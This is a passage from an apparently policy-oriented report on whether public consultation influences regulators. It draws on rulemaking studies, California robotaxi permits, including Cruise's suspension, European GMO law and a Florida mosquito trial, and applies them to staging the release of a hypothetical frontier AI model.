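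Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke only afterward, when the goal was already fixed, and then those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of being heard. The stakes were low, and students given a work target are in a very different position from a hospital facing a cyberattack. Still, the result suggests that a developer could win some acceptance for Model M by holding a hearing after it had settled the plan, and more by holding the hearing earlier and ignoring it, as long as nobody found out.

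MacCoun describes a judge who used the effect deliberately. The lawyers in an injury case had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that she might refuse it because she wanted a hearing. So the judge staged one. He wore his robe, had her sit in the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom, and listened to her account. She then accepted the settlement. Critics call this "false consciousness," meaning that token signs of respect distract people from an unfair result.

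Surveys of participants can't settle whether a consultation changed the outcome. According to research MacCoun cites, people who don't yet know the outcome prefer whichever procedure seems likely to get them what they want. Once they know it, they judge the procedure by how well they were treated. A questionnaire at the end of Model M's consultation would therefore measure how well officials treated participants more than how much the comments influenced the decision.

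Defenders of legitimation reply that acceptance is valuable if the decision is sound. People who have to share scarce things often disagree, and a society works better if the losers can live with the result. If 60 days is the right length for Model M's first stage, for example, it is better for customers to wait patiently than to buy stolen accounts. MacCoun cites a study of non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine US states. People's acceptance of the arbitrator's award was more closely associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a coefficient of 0.47, on a scale that makes the two comparable) than with the size of the award (0.20). The study can't prove that fairness caused the acceptance, but the pattern fits the experiments.

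Legitimation can determine which option an authority chooses. Pfeffer recounts that before Ireland's citizens' assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, politicians widely recognised that the law needed to change but feared their voters. An assembly let them share the responsibility. If they would not have acted otherwise, the assembly influenced the outcome by making the change acceptable, even if it told them nothing new.

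Acceptance of a decision is not evidence that it is sound. If the filters on Model M are too weak, a well-run hearing that calms critics makes things worse, because the people most likely to notice the problem stop pressing the regulator about it.

### When asking makes things worse

Consultation can also reduce acceptance. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2026) reports an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium that compared ordinary decisions by elected representatives with decisions in which the government first asked a citizen panel for advice. Compared with having no panel, political support tended to be higher if the government adopted all the panel's recommendations and lower if it did not adopt them.

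When people have a say and then find that it counted for nothing, psychologists call their disappointment the frustration effect. It also appears in workplaces, where employees who think their manager asks for opinions without meaning to use them tend to stop offering any. This would be a serious loss for a regulator that depends on outsiders to report flaws.

These findings seem to conflict with the 1990 experiment, where even comments that could not change the goal raised the ratings. The likely explanation is that the students who spoke late knew the goal was already set, so they did not expect to change it and were not disappointed. If that is right, a regulator should say plainly what is still open. When a contract or a law has already fixed part of Model M's plan, the regulator should disclose this in the consultation paper and ask only about the rest.

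### Depositing the preferred plan

All four attribution tests depend on records that the developer or the regulator mostly controls. A stronger test would require a written record of the developer's real intentions, made before anyone comments. This resembles preregistration in science, where researchers publish their hypothesis before collecting data.

The day before the developer files its plan, it would give an auditor or another independent third party a sealed statement of the release it wants. The statement would cover the same items as the plan (stages, users, safeguards and gates) and any changes the company is already considering. An executive with the power to approve the release would sign it, since the sales and safety teams may want different things. The developer could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.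 After the final decision, the third party would open the statement and publish an item-by-item comparison with the decision, because consultation could have influenced only the items that differ.

The deposit's main benefit is exposing sham concessions. Suppose Model M's developer is willing to accept a filter pass mark of 97 per cent, but files a plan with 95 so that it has something to concede. Commenters object, the developer raises the figure to 97, and everyone records a 3 on the outcome scale. If the sealed statement shows that the developer would already have accepted 97, the real score is 0.

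A developer could lie in the deposit too, by describing a more reckless plan than it wants and later appearing to give way. The third party should check the statement against customer contracts, server orders and board papers. The regulator should also avoid rewarding developers for seeming responsive, since such rewards would be the main reason to lie.

The deposit doesn't capture anticipatory influence, because by the day before filing the developer has already adapted its plan to the review it expects. Another deposit at the start of training would capture more of this influence. But a developer knows little about its model at that point, and many later changes to the plan would just reflect what it learned from testing.

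Test results that arrive during the consultation cause a similar problem, since they can change a plan regardless of the comments. To separate the effect of the results from that of the comments, the regulator could ask two officials who take no part in the real decision to write their own joint decision, using all the evidence except the comments, and seal it before the real one came out. Where the two decisions differ, the comments may be the reason. With a single plan, the difference could equally come from ordinary disagreement between officials, so the regulator would need to repeat the exercise over perhaps 20 or 30 plans and look for a pattern. If each official spent three weeks on a plan, the exercise would add six staff-weeks to a full review, which took 40 in the earlier screening example.

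## Evidence from environmental assessment and rulemaking

Public agencies have sought public comment on dams, power lines and regulations for decades, but they have rarely recorded beforehand what they would have decided without it. Researchers therefore infer its influence by comparing drafts with final documents, coding published accounts of many consultations, or questioning participants. Most of this work is American and deals with decisions that took years, so applying it to frontier models requires caution.

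### Comments on a finished draft

For many years, the main chance to comment on a large federal project in the United States came after the agency had published a draft impact statement, which usually justified the alternative it preferred. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, tested whether these comments changed the final statement. They found 47 water and energy projects in California, such as dams, solar farms and flood defences, with final statements published between 2012 and 2017. They could obtain the draft, the comments and the final statement for 27 of them.

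The drafts had a median length of 475 pages, so the researchers trained a neural network to recognise irrelevant sentences and sort the rest into seven subjects: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, aesthetics, social and cultural resources, and climate change. They then calculated each subject's share of the sorted sentences in the draft, the comments and the final statement. If officials had worked the comments into their analysis, the subjects that commenters cared about should have had a larger share of the final statement than of the draft.

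Commenters emphasized different subjects than the draft environmental impact statements did, and their concerns varied considerably from project to project. The final statements were 30 pages longer on average than the drafts, but the average change in a subject's share of the text was not significantly different from zero for any of the seven subjects.

Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude. An agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered species in the same number of words, and the software would not detect it. The researchers saw no such reversal in the statements they coded by hand. The software would also miss a change to Model M's first stage from 30 days to 60, because only one number in the plan would change. The researchers left out the appendices, where agencies answer comments, and a sample of 27 can easily miss small shifts. Still, the result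 agrees with a 2014 study by Eckerd, which they cite. It found that more than half of the comments on impact statements received only minimal acknowledgement, and up to 80 per cent did at some agencies.

Comments on regulations seem to have more effect. US agencies normally make rules through notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, taking comments, and then publishing the final rule with an explanation. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, a review of how commenters influence agencies, lists studies that found systematic influence at the Federal Reserve Board, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Departments of Transportation and Labor. It treats it as settled that comments sometimes matter.

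Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Some of this influence may be deserved, since a company that runs the equipment in question can often tell an agency something it didn't know. Businesses are also well placed to find out what an agency is already prepared to concede and then ask for it, which would look like influence in the data.

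In a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence on the rules. This suggests that legislators who closely follow an AI regulator's reviews could limit the influence of the developers who comment most.

Sending large numbers of comments appears to achieve very little. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments, during EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. It found a limited procedural response to the campaigns from the agency, but no substantive response in the rules.

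A regulator that answers each argument once, as proposed for Model M, would treat campaigns in much the same way. The case against this is that agencies, as Balla and colleagues point out, routinely have authority over the kind of value-laden questions that campaigns raise. Fifty thousand copies of one letter contain no more facts than a single copy, but they are some evidence of how strongly people feel, and how much risk is acceptable depends partly on how people feel about it. The campaign result is also only an association from one agency, and a campaign may have stopped the agency from weakening a rule, which would not show up as a change in the text.

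A substantive change after comments can make an agency look more responsive than it was. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies respond positively to a non-trivial portion of the substantive comments on highly controversial rules, and it offers three explanations. Political oversight may make the procedure work as intended. Agencies may also "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can retreat later, or they may look for comments they can accept without changing the core of the rule. The sealed statement of intentions proposed earlier would reveal over-proposing, but not whether an agency had looked for comments that were easy to accept.

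### Participation before the draft exists

All the studies cited so far concern comments on a text that an agency had already written. The legal scholars Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before that, when they set their agendas and develop their proposals. Agencies also generally need outside information most, and are most open to other courses of action, at those earlier stages.

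The best test of this idea comes from the Department of Transportation. An agency can publish an advance notice, which asks for views on a possible rule before the agency drafts it. *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development* (Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, 2009) analysed almost 500 comments on 36 rules that began this way. It was, by its own account, the first empirical assessment of commenters' influence at this stage. The study found that early commenters had a strong effect, helping both to shape the content of later regulations and to stop regulations they did not want.

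Stopping a rule is a much bigger change than any reported in the studies of finished drafts. But an agency chooses whether to publish an advance notice, and it is more likely to do so when it is undecided. The 36 rules may therefore be the ones on which the department was easiest to persuade. Every rule in the sample began with a notice, so the study has no comparison group without one. Agencies also drop rules for reasons unrelated to comments, such as a change of government or a shortage of money.

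Ulibarri and colleagues offer some indirect support from impact statements. They noticed that agencies often reported considering ten or more alternatives during scoping but compared only three in the draft: no action, the proposed project and a slightly modified version of it. Even when a draft contained more, it was clear that only one or two were under serious consideration, so agencies had ruled out most of the options before people could comment on the draft.

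People may have influenced that earlier selection. The researchers could not check, because scoping records are seldom public, but they suggest that such influence could explain part of their negative result. If residents had already persuaded an agency to study noise, the draft would cover noise and there would be nothing left to change. They also suggest that officials and consultants with decades of experience know what people will object to and deal with it in advance, which would be anticipatory influence.

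They also cite a 2013 study by Hansen and colleagues, in which the assessment document had little effect on the final decisions, but the working group formed to prepare it influenced them. If that is typical, people who help write the options have more influence than people who are asked to comment on them.

The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed a much larger body of research in a 2008 book edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern. *Practice*, its chapter on how to organise participation, concludes that decisions are better and more legitimate when affected people help to define the problem. One reason is that people who see a problem differently also disagree about which evidence is relevant. When considering Model M's release, a software company may focus on how many flaws the model finds, while a hospital worries about how fast it can install repairs.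 If the regulator starts with the company's view of the problem, it will collect plenty of evidence about flaws but none about how fast hospitals can install the repairs.

According to the National Academies, a consultation that ends too early misses the latest information, and one that starts too late may still be going on when the agency has to decide. The advice to involve people "early and often" probably needs refining, because different phases call for different kinds of input. Broad participation seems especially important when an agency formulates the problem and again when it interprets the scientific results. For a frontier model, that interpretation would come after the laboratory tests, which supports the two rounds of comment planned for Model M.

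Evidence from outside the United States supports a similar conclusion, but it concerns the quality of reports. The Japan International Cooperation Agency requires environmental reports on the infrastructure it funds in developing countries. In *Improving the quality of environmental impacts assessment reports*, Kamijo and Huang (2016) graded 120 of these reports from 2001 to 2012 with the Lee-Colley review package, a standard set of criteria. They found that analysing alternatives and involving the public could both be key factors in better reports.

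An earlier working paper, *A Verification of the Effectiveness of Alternatives Analysis and Public Involvement* (Kamijo, 2015), has more detail on timing. It groups projects by whether the public took part at one, two or three stages, and concludes that a good report needs an analysis of alternatives, public involvement both at scoping and during the preparation of the report, and at least nine assessed effects. *Determinants of the EIA Report Quality for Development Cooperation Projects* (Kamijo and Huang, 2019) extended the sample to 160 reports and found that alternatives analysis and public involvement were linked in their effect on quality. This makes sense, since local people are a good source of alternatives and have more to say when there are options to choose between.

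Kamijo's working paper and the 2016 study both used path analysis, which estimates how strong each link in an assumed chain of causes would be but cannot establish that the chain is right. Good funding and a careful manager may lead to both more meetings and a better report. Part of the association between meetings and report quality may also come from the grading, since the 2019 study grades the treatment of alternatives and public involvement. A good report can also precede a bad decision, since a clear and thorough comparison of Model M's options would earn a high grade even if the regulator ignored it.

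### Early consultation compared with late

None of these studies varied how early the public was consulted on similar decisions and then compared what the authorities chose. The table shows how close each comes to that design. The scores on the outcome scale are rough conversions of the studies' findings, because the researchers did not use that scale.

| Study | When people took part | What the researchers measured | Place on the outcome scale | Does it compare early with late? |
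|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulibarri and colleagues | After the draft | Share of text on each subject | 0, and the method could not detect more than a 1 | No, late only |
| Yackee and Yackee | After the proposal | Content of final rules | Somewhere from 1 to 3 for business, about 0 for others | No, late only |
| Balla and colleagues | After the proposal | The agency's response to campaigns | 0, or 1 where the agency added a reply | No, late only |
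| Naughton and colleagues | Before the proposal | Content of later rules, and rules that commenters blocked | Up to 4 | No, early only |
| Kamijo; Kamijo and Huang | At one or more stages | Quality of reports | Cannot be placed | Partly, by the number and type of stages |

The only 4 in the table comes from early participation. In the studies of late consultation, comments changed the content of rules at most, and there is no sign that an agency abandoned its preferred option for another. Early consultation therefore probably has more effect on the choice between options, while late consultation seems mostly to modify the option already chosen. It is harder to tell how much of the late effect is better mitigation and how much is new wording, because the study of impact statements could not detect mitigation and a change in a rule's content could be either.

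Early comments can seem more influential than late ones because agencies change their minds more often at the beginning, whether or not anyone writes to them. Suppose that, without comments, agencies switch to another option in 30 per cent of cases before they publish a draft and in 3 per cent afterwards, and that comments add 5 percentage points at either stage. Researchers would then see a switch in 35 per cent of early consultations and 8 per cent of late ones. Early comments would look more than four times as powerful, although their effect was the same.

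Some groups can also influence a rule late in the process. The White House budget office reviews important regulations after the agency has drafted them, and interest groups can lobby it during that review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that were reviewed this way. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rules, and a change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. So some groups may still be able to change a text that looks finished to the public. This is another reason for an AI regulator to publish any contacts it has with developers between the close of comments and the decision.

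A regulator could measure the effect of timing with a randomised trial. Every plan would get a round of comments on the finished options, and a randomly chosen half would also get an earlier round on the purpose and the alternatives. Suppose the earlier round raised the share of plans that end with an altered stage or a different option from 20 to 40 per cent. The regulator would need about 80 plans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. With the ten reviews a year assumed in the screening example, the trial would take 16 years. A large department that writes many rules could finish the same trial much sooner, and the result would be better evidence about timing than anything described above.

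### Effects on the quality of decisions

A consultation could improve a decision, for instance by finding a mistake, even if it had little influence on which option was chosen. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford made the largest attempt to measure this, which they describe in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (2001) and in their better-known book *Democracy in Practice* (2002). They screened more than 1,800 published accounts of public involvement in American environmental decisions since 1970 and kept the 239 that contained enough information. Three researchers coded each case for more than 100 attributes, mostly as low, medium or high. For about a tenth of the cases, two coders worked independently and had to agree at least two thirds of the time.

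The results look encouraging. Participation scored high on improving the quality of the decision in 68 per cent of the cases with usable data, and low in 18 per cent. It scored high on bringing public values into the decision in 58 per cent and low in 15 per cent. Results were weakest for building trust in the agency, where 45 per cent of cases scored high and 41 per cent low. These scores cannot be converted to the outcome scale, because a case could score high on quality whether participation corrected a figure or led to a completely different plan.

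Published cases are not a random sample, because people prefer to write about consultations that went well. Beierle and Cayford found some bias towards successful cases, though not enough to change their main conclusions. If a successful case were twice as likely to be published as an unsuccessful one, a true success rate of about 52 per cent would appear as 68 per cent. The data also had many gaps, and the researchers could score trust in only 86 of the 239 cases. The study has no comparison group of decisions made without public participation.

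The study does compare different forms of participation. *The Effects of Public Participation*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, reports that fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings in Beierle and Cayford's book were highly successful, compared with more than 90 per cent of the negotiations and mediations. This seems to strongly favour having a small group negotiate Model M's stages until everyone agrees.

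Beierle and Cayford measured success among the people who took part, and the intensive methods achieved it partly by keeping others out. Small groups seeking consensus resolved a conflict in 73 cases, and in 36 per cent of these they made agreement possible, or at least easier, by excluding certain groups, losing dissenters or avoiding difficult issues. In one such case, business, environmental groups and regulators agreed on rules for cleaner petrol. The rules then caused an outcry among motorists, who had to pay for them and whom nobody had consulted. In another, 11 people near Rochester, New York, reached consensus on how to control the local deer. Opponents obtained a court order that delayed the plan, and somebody left fake pipe bombs at two supporters' homes.

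Studies that directly compare more and less participatory procedures avoid some of these problems. Laura Langbein compared six conventional EPA rulemakings with eight in which the affected groups negotiated the rule, and surveyed 152 participants. The negotiated rules received better ratings on 13 of 15 points, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but the two groups of rules went to court equally often. The National Academies warn that people who liked one aspect of a procedure may have rated its other aspects highly too, and that participants in the same rulemaking probably influenced each other's opinions.

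Researchers found the same gap between ratings and behaviour when they compared 20 estuaries in a national programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme thought their policies more effective and reported more trust, but they did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have taken on estuaries that were harder to manage, or its progress may have been largely symbolic.

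Two experiments help to separate whether consultation improves decisions from whether it makes them more acceptable. In the first, Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. Those who were told that the public had taken part in the decision were significantly more supportive of it, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. In the second, people said how much they would pay to plant trees that offset carbon emissions, some after a short group discussion and some without one. The discussion led people to consider more factors and rely less on their existing views, but it did not change the average amount they would pay.

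The National Academies concluded that public participation is, on average, associated with better and more legitimate decisions, but that it sometimes makes things worse, and that the outcome depends largely on how an agency runs it. They acknowledged that researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it. They found some reassurance in a separate field, the study of global assessments of problems such as climate change and ozone depletion. Those researchers had not set out to study public participation, but they concluded that it explained much of why some assessments influenced policy and others did not.

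The conclusion seems fair, though it supports Model M's review less than it first appears. Much of the good evidence comes from processes far more intensive than a comment period. For example, among eight advisory boards on the clean-up of nuclear weapons sites, the two that had committees and met for two days every other month did best. Four that had the same committees but met for only three or four hours a month were in the middle, and the two with neither committees nor two-day meetings came last. A calendar with one evening hearing is more like the boards that came last than those that did best. The funded studies and vetted reviewers proposed for Model M would bring its review closer to the best boards.

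### Organised interests, cost and delay

Critics of public participation say that it slows decisions, that it can make them worse by including people who don't know the science, and that organised interests dominate it, so that "the public" is mostly companies and their lawyers. Occupational Health & Safety's *Public Involvement Helpful to Environmental Decision Making* (2008) reports the first two complaints.

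The complaint that the public knows too little has the least support. According to the 2008 review, substantial evidence indicates that participation is more likely to improve the quality of decisions than to undermine it, even though scientists are usually in the best position to analyse environmental effects. Ignorance could be a larger problem for a frontier model, because fewer people have used the model before its review than have seen a river before it is dammed.

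The complaint about organised interests is largely right. Participants resembled the wider public in income, education and similar respects in only about a quarter of Beierle and Cayford's cases. Ulibarri and colleagues cite research in which organised groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive response to their comments on impact statements. The National Academies note that even open procedures tend to attract well-organised groups. Agencies sometimes choose the participants themselves to make sure that others are included.

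*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on comments submitted about regulations. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests tended to send enormous submissions that seemed designed for "packing the record", or filling the file with material for a later lawsuit. In a review of Model M, the developer's competitor might submit 3,000 pages while a hospital sends an email. If officials divide their time in proportion to length, they will spend almost all of it on the competitor's submission.

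Holding the consultation earlier would not solve this and might make it worse. Holm and Goodwin note that other research has documented extensive influence by organised commenters before and during the formal comment period. An early round is harder for outsiders to use, because there is less to read, the questions are more abstract and few people have heard of the proposal. If early comments have the most effect on the choice between options, the groups that have the money to watch for early rounds have the most to gain. For Model M, this means funding participation in the first round as well as the second. A hospital association that receives a grant only after the regulator has published the options can criticise the stages, but has missed the chance to propose different ones.

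The evidence is more consistent for keeping people involved throughout than for involving as many as possible. A review of 25 studies of participation in the US Forest Service, cited by the National Academies, found that 12 supported a comprehensive and sustained process as a key to success and none counted against it. Ten supported broad or inclusive participation, and 6 counted against it. A regulator still needs someone from each affected group.

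Participation takes money and time. Intensive methods can be too expensive for some decisions, and each additional participant adds work. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports the Research Council's view that the inevitable delays are usually worthwhile. Whether they are depends on the authority's willingness to learn. According to the 2008 review, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, agencies need a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions". If officials have already decided, consultation can at best make their decision more accepted.

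The favourable judgement on delay also concerned decisions that last much longer than the few weeks a frontier model spends in the lead. However, consultation can also prevent delays. A presidential commission on risk argued in 1997 that involving communities from the start should reduce the long delays that often followed when the EPA proposed a solution before discussing goals and costs with the people affected. The court order over the Rochester deer plan is a small example of this problem.

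For Model M, the early round also adds less delay, because it can finish before training does. The delay comes from the later round, which has to include the test results.

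## Evidence from staged releases of robotaxis and modified organisms

Self-driving taxis in California and genetically modified organisms in Europe and Florida are closer comparisons for a frontier model than a dam or a federal rule, because regulators allowed their release in stages and took public comments along the way. The few such cases show what people asked for and what the regulators then did. In one case, a serious accident happened soon after the decision, so its effect can be compared with that of the comments.

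### California's permits for robotaxis

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, decides whether they may carry the public and charge fares. The table lists the steps roughly from most to least cautious, though a company can hold several permits at once.

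| What the company may do | Who permits it | Is there a formal protest period? |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | DMV | No |
| Test without a driver | DMV | No |
| Carry passengers free of charge, with or without a safety driver | CPUC, through its pilot permits | No |
| Charge fares with a safety driver | CPUC | No |
| Charge fares without a driver | CPUC, once the DMV has issued a deployment permit | Yes, 20 days |
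| Extend paid driverless service to new areas or hours | DMV, then CPUC | Yes, 20 days |

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) explains that anyone may protest, including groups and cities, but the permitted grounds are much narrower. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a protester can, for example, point to a material error or a breach of the commission's orders, but cannot reopen an earlier order or object on policy grounds to something the rules already allow.

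The company's main document is a passenger safety plan, which describes, for example, how riders identify their car and contact staff during the trip. It is the closest thing to a deployment plan, but it is not required to include any gates.

### San Francisco's objections and the vote of August 2023

Cruise applied first, in November 2021. A disability rights group protested, three San Francisco agencies sent comments, and Cruise (2021) replied. In June 2022, the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* required the company to file a new plan before changing its hours, area, road types, speeds or weather conditions. Cruise later described the limited start as its own incremental approach, so the limits are not good evidence that the comments had an effect.

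In December 2022, Cruise asked to extend its paid service to the whole city at all hours. Alphabet's Waymo applied for its first paid driverless permit the same week. San Francisco's transport and disability agencies protested both applications. They had records of 92 unplanned stops reported through emergency calls between late May and the end of December, most involving Cruise cars. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and trams, run over a fire hose and driven into emergency scenes. The companies' data was public only in redacted form, so the city could not tell whether Waymo had fewer incidents because its cars drove better or because they drove less.

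The commission published a draft approval in May 2023. In reply, SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), filed by the city's transport agency with two others, put forward other options for Cruise:

- postpone the decision until new rules on data reporting were in force
- carry out an environmental review and establish the facts first
- approve a limited expansion, with restrictions on hours, area and fleet size that the commission would lift as the data showed improvement

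The limited expansion would have been a staged deployment with gates, though the city did not use those words.

The commission instead approved what Cruise had asked for. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) records that staff reclassified the city's protest as a mere "response" because it raised policy objections and matters that earlier orders had settled. The commission still answered it at some length and agreed that stalled cars and intrusions into fire scenes were hazards. But its general 2020 decision on driverless service had set no order of stages and no performance threshold, so a complete and reasonable safety plan was enough for approval. The commission left the cars' on-road safety to the DMV and refused to limit the fleet's size.

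The commission also refused the environmental review. It had earlier called the effects of initial deployment "far too speculative" to assess, and it now said that this stage would produce the data a review would need. This argument has some merit, since nobody can measure a service that does not exist. But a regulator can repeat it at every stage until the last, so it justifies going ahead only if each stage is small.

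The two sides also disagreed about crashes. The city calculated that Cruise's cars had injury collisions at a much higher rate than human drivers. The commission objected that the calculation covered only about 790,000 miles, and that a safety driver had been on board in three of the four collisions. It was right that four collisions are too few for a reliable rate, but the same shortage of data weakened its own finding that Cruise had a good safety record. Commissioner John Reynolds, quoted by CPUC (2023) on the day of the vote, conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

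On 10 August 2023, the commission heard six and a half hours of public comment, according to Mission Local (2023), and then approved both applications with one commissioner absent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) gives the vote as 3 to 1. Cruise's application had drawn 39 letters of support and only three critical submissions. The supporters included organisations of blind people, who stand to gain a lot from driverless cars.

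The CPUC's June draft of the Cruise resolution already gave the company the same permission as the August text. The commission's revisions added a mention of first responders, a promise to work more closely with the DMV, and a reminder that it could suspend permits. It also postponed the vote twice while it sought better incident data from the companies, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*. The vote came six weeks after the date on the June draft.

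The decision was also narrower than the long hearing suggests. Both companies could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. A refusal would have stopped them charging for more of those rides and probably slowed their growth, but the cars would have stayed on the streets. The two agencies had already decided to allow driverless cars in the city by the time it could formally protest.

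### The Cruise collision and the suspension

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request. In a more serious accident on 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

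Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The officials learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October, according to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023). On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists both unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds, so it is impossible to say whether the accident alone would have led to such a severe response.

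Under the commission's rules, the DMV's suspension also automatically stopped Cruise's paid driverless service. In December, CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered the company to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information. Cruise paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. As of February 2026, CPUC still listed the 2023 approval as stayed.

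The city's objections had produced a delay of about six weeks, some additional wording and a promise of better data. The collision and the missing video led to the removal of every driverless Cruise car from California's roads in 22 days. The comments score 1 on the outcome scale, where 0 means that nothing changed and 4 means that the authority chose another option or the plan was withdrawn. The suspension would score 4, but it does not count as public influence because an incident explains it better than the comments do.

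The city was right that the cars were not ready, but its proposed limits might not have prevented this accident even if the commission had adopted them. The collision happened downtown at about 9.30 p.m. The city wanted to keep paid driverless service out of downtown, but Cruise could have sent the same car there on a free ride. Only a limit on all driverless operation would have reliably kept the car away, and the protest could not obtain one.

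### Waymo's permits up to 2026

San Francisco challenged Waymo's permit in court and lost in 2025. *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the court would overturn the California Public Utilities Commission's findings only if no reasonable person could have reached them. The court also counted it against the city that nobody had challenged the general decision of 2020, which made passenger safety the commission's main concern and left road safety to the DMV. That decision preceded any driverless service in San Francisco, so the city would have had to challenge the standard before it had any evidence to support an objection.

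Waymo's later expansions followed the same pattern.

| Filed | New service | Protests | Letters of support | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 5 | 81 | 42 days |
| March 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José | 0 | 23 | 54 days |
| January 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 2 | 29 | 198 days |

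The 2024 protesters included the County of San Mateo and Los Angeles's transport department, according to CPUC (2024). Several asked the full commission to review the staff's approval. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* proposed upholding the approval, and the commission did so in June. Waymo could operate in the meantime. The 2025 figures for support and opposition come from Asian Journal's *Waymo's Robotaxis Get Green Light to Roll Into San Jose*.

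San Diego's transit authority protested Waymo's 2026 application to expand, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. It said a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had shown this risk. The authority's taxi committee also protested, fearing for drivers' jobs. CPUC staff ruled both protests out of scope and told the protesters to take their policy concerns to a separate rulemaking. But on 1 May they asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and rider safety during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later, the public had ten more days to comment, and the CPUC approved the expansion on 14 August.

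The transit authority may have prompted the question about disruptions, but its influence is unproven. The staff did not credit it in their letter, and the power cut was reason enough to ask. The extra information scores 1.

San Francisco may have had more effect on the rules than on any permit. It had complained that nobody could ticket a driverless car for a moving violation and that companies did not have to report unplanned stops. The California DMV expected to finalise rules in 2026 requiring companies to report immobilised vehicles and police notices of traffic violations. These proposals closely match the city's complaints, though others had called for similar rules. This kind of influence affects later permits, but not the release that people were commenting on.

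### The step-by-step principle for modified organisms

The preamble to Directive 2001/18/EC, the European law on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, sets out a step-by-step principle. The developer gradually reduces containment and increases the scale of release, taking the next step only if an evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on human health and the environment indicates that it can. A modified maize plant, for example, goes from the greenhouse to field trials and only then to market. This is very close to a gate, except that the directive gives no numerical pass mark and authorities judge each case separately.

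Before a field trial, the developer must send the national authority an assessment of the environmental risks and get its written consent. The authority has 90 days to decide. It must also consult the public for a reasonable period, which it sets and which can extend the deadline by at most 30 days. After the trial, the developer reports the results. Selling the organism requires a new application, and the public has 30 days to comment on it. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years before it must be renewed. If new information about the risks appears, the developer must act on it and inform the authority, which can change, suspend or end the release.

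California's scheme lacked this link between the stages. San Francisco had collected evidence from the first stage, but the commission's standard for the second did not require it. Under the European rules, evidence of harm in a trial bears directly on the next decision.

It is less clear how much the comments achieve. Authorities decide mainly on risks to health and the environment, whereas many opponents of modified crops also object on economic or ethical grounds. A 2015 amendment let national governments ban the cultivation of an approved crop for other reasons, such as land use or effects on farmers, and 17 countries and four regions soon opted out. This changed where companies could grow modified crops far more than any comment period seems to have done. But the change came from governments, which answer to voters, so it cannot be counted on the outcome scale as an effect of consultation.

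### The mosquito trial in the Florida Keys

The trial in the Florida Keys gave local people a more direct say. Oxitec, a British company, breeds modified males of *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito species that spreads dengue and Zika. The males do not bite, and they pass on a gene that kills their offspring before adulthood. The local mosquito control district planned a first trial at Key Haven, a small residential community near Key West. In August 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration found that a trial there would have no significant environmental impact.

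On 8 November 2016, residents voted in two non-binding referendums. About 58 per cent of voters across the county supported a trial, but about 65 per cent of those in Key Haven opposed it. Because the wider electorate supported the trial, the district's board voted later that month to go ahead, but elsewhere in the county. The neighbours had changed the location of the first stage, which scores 3.

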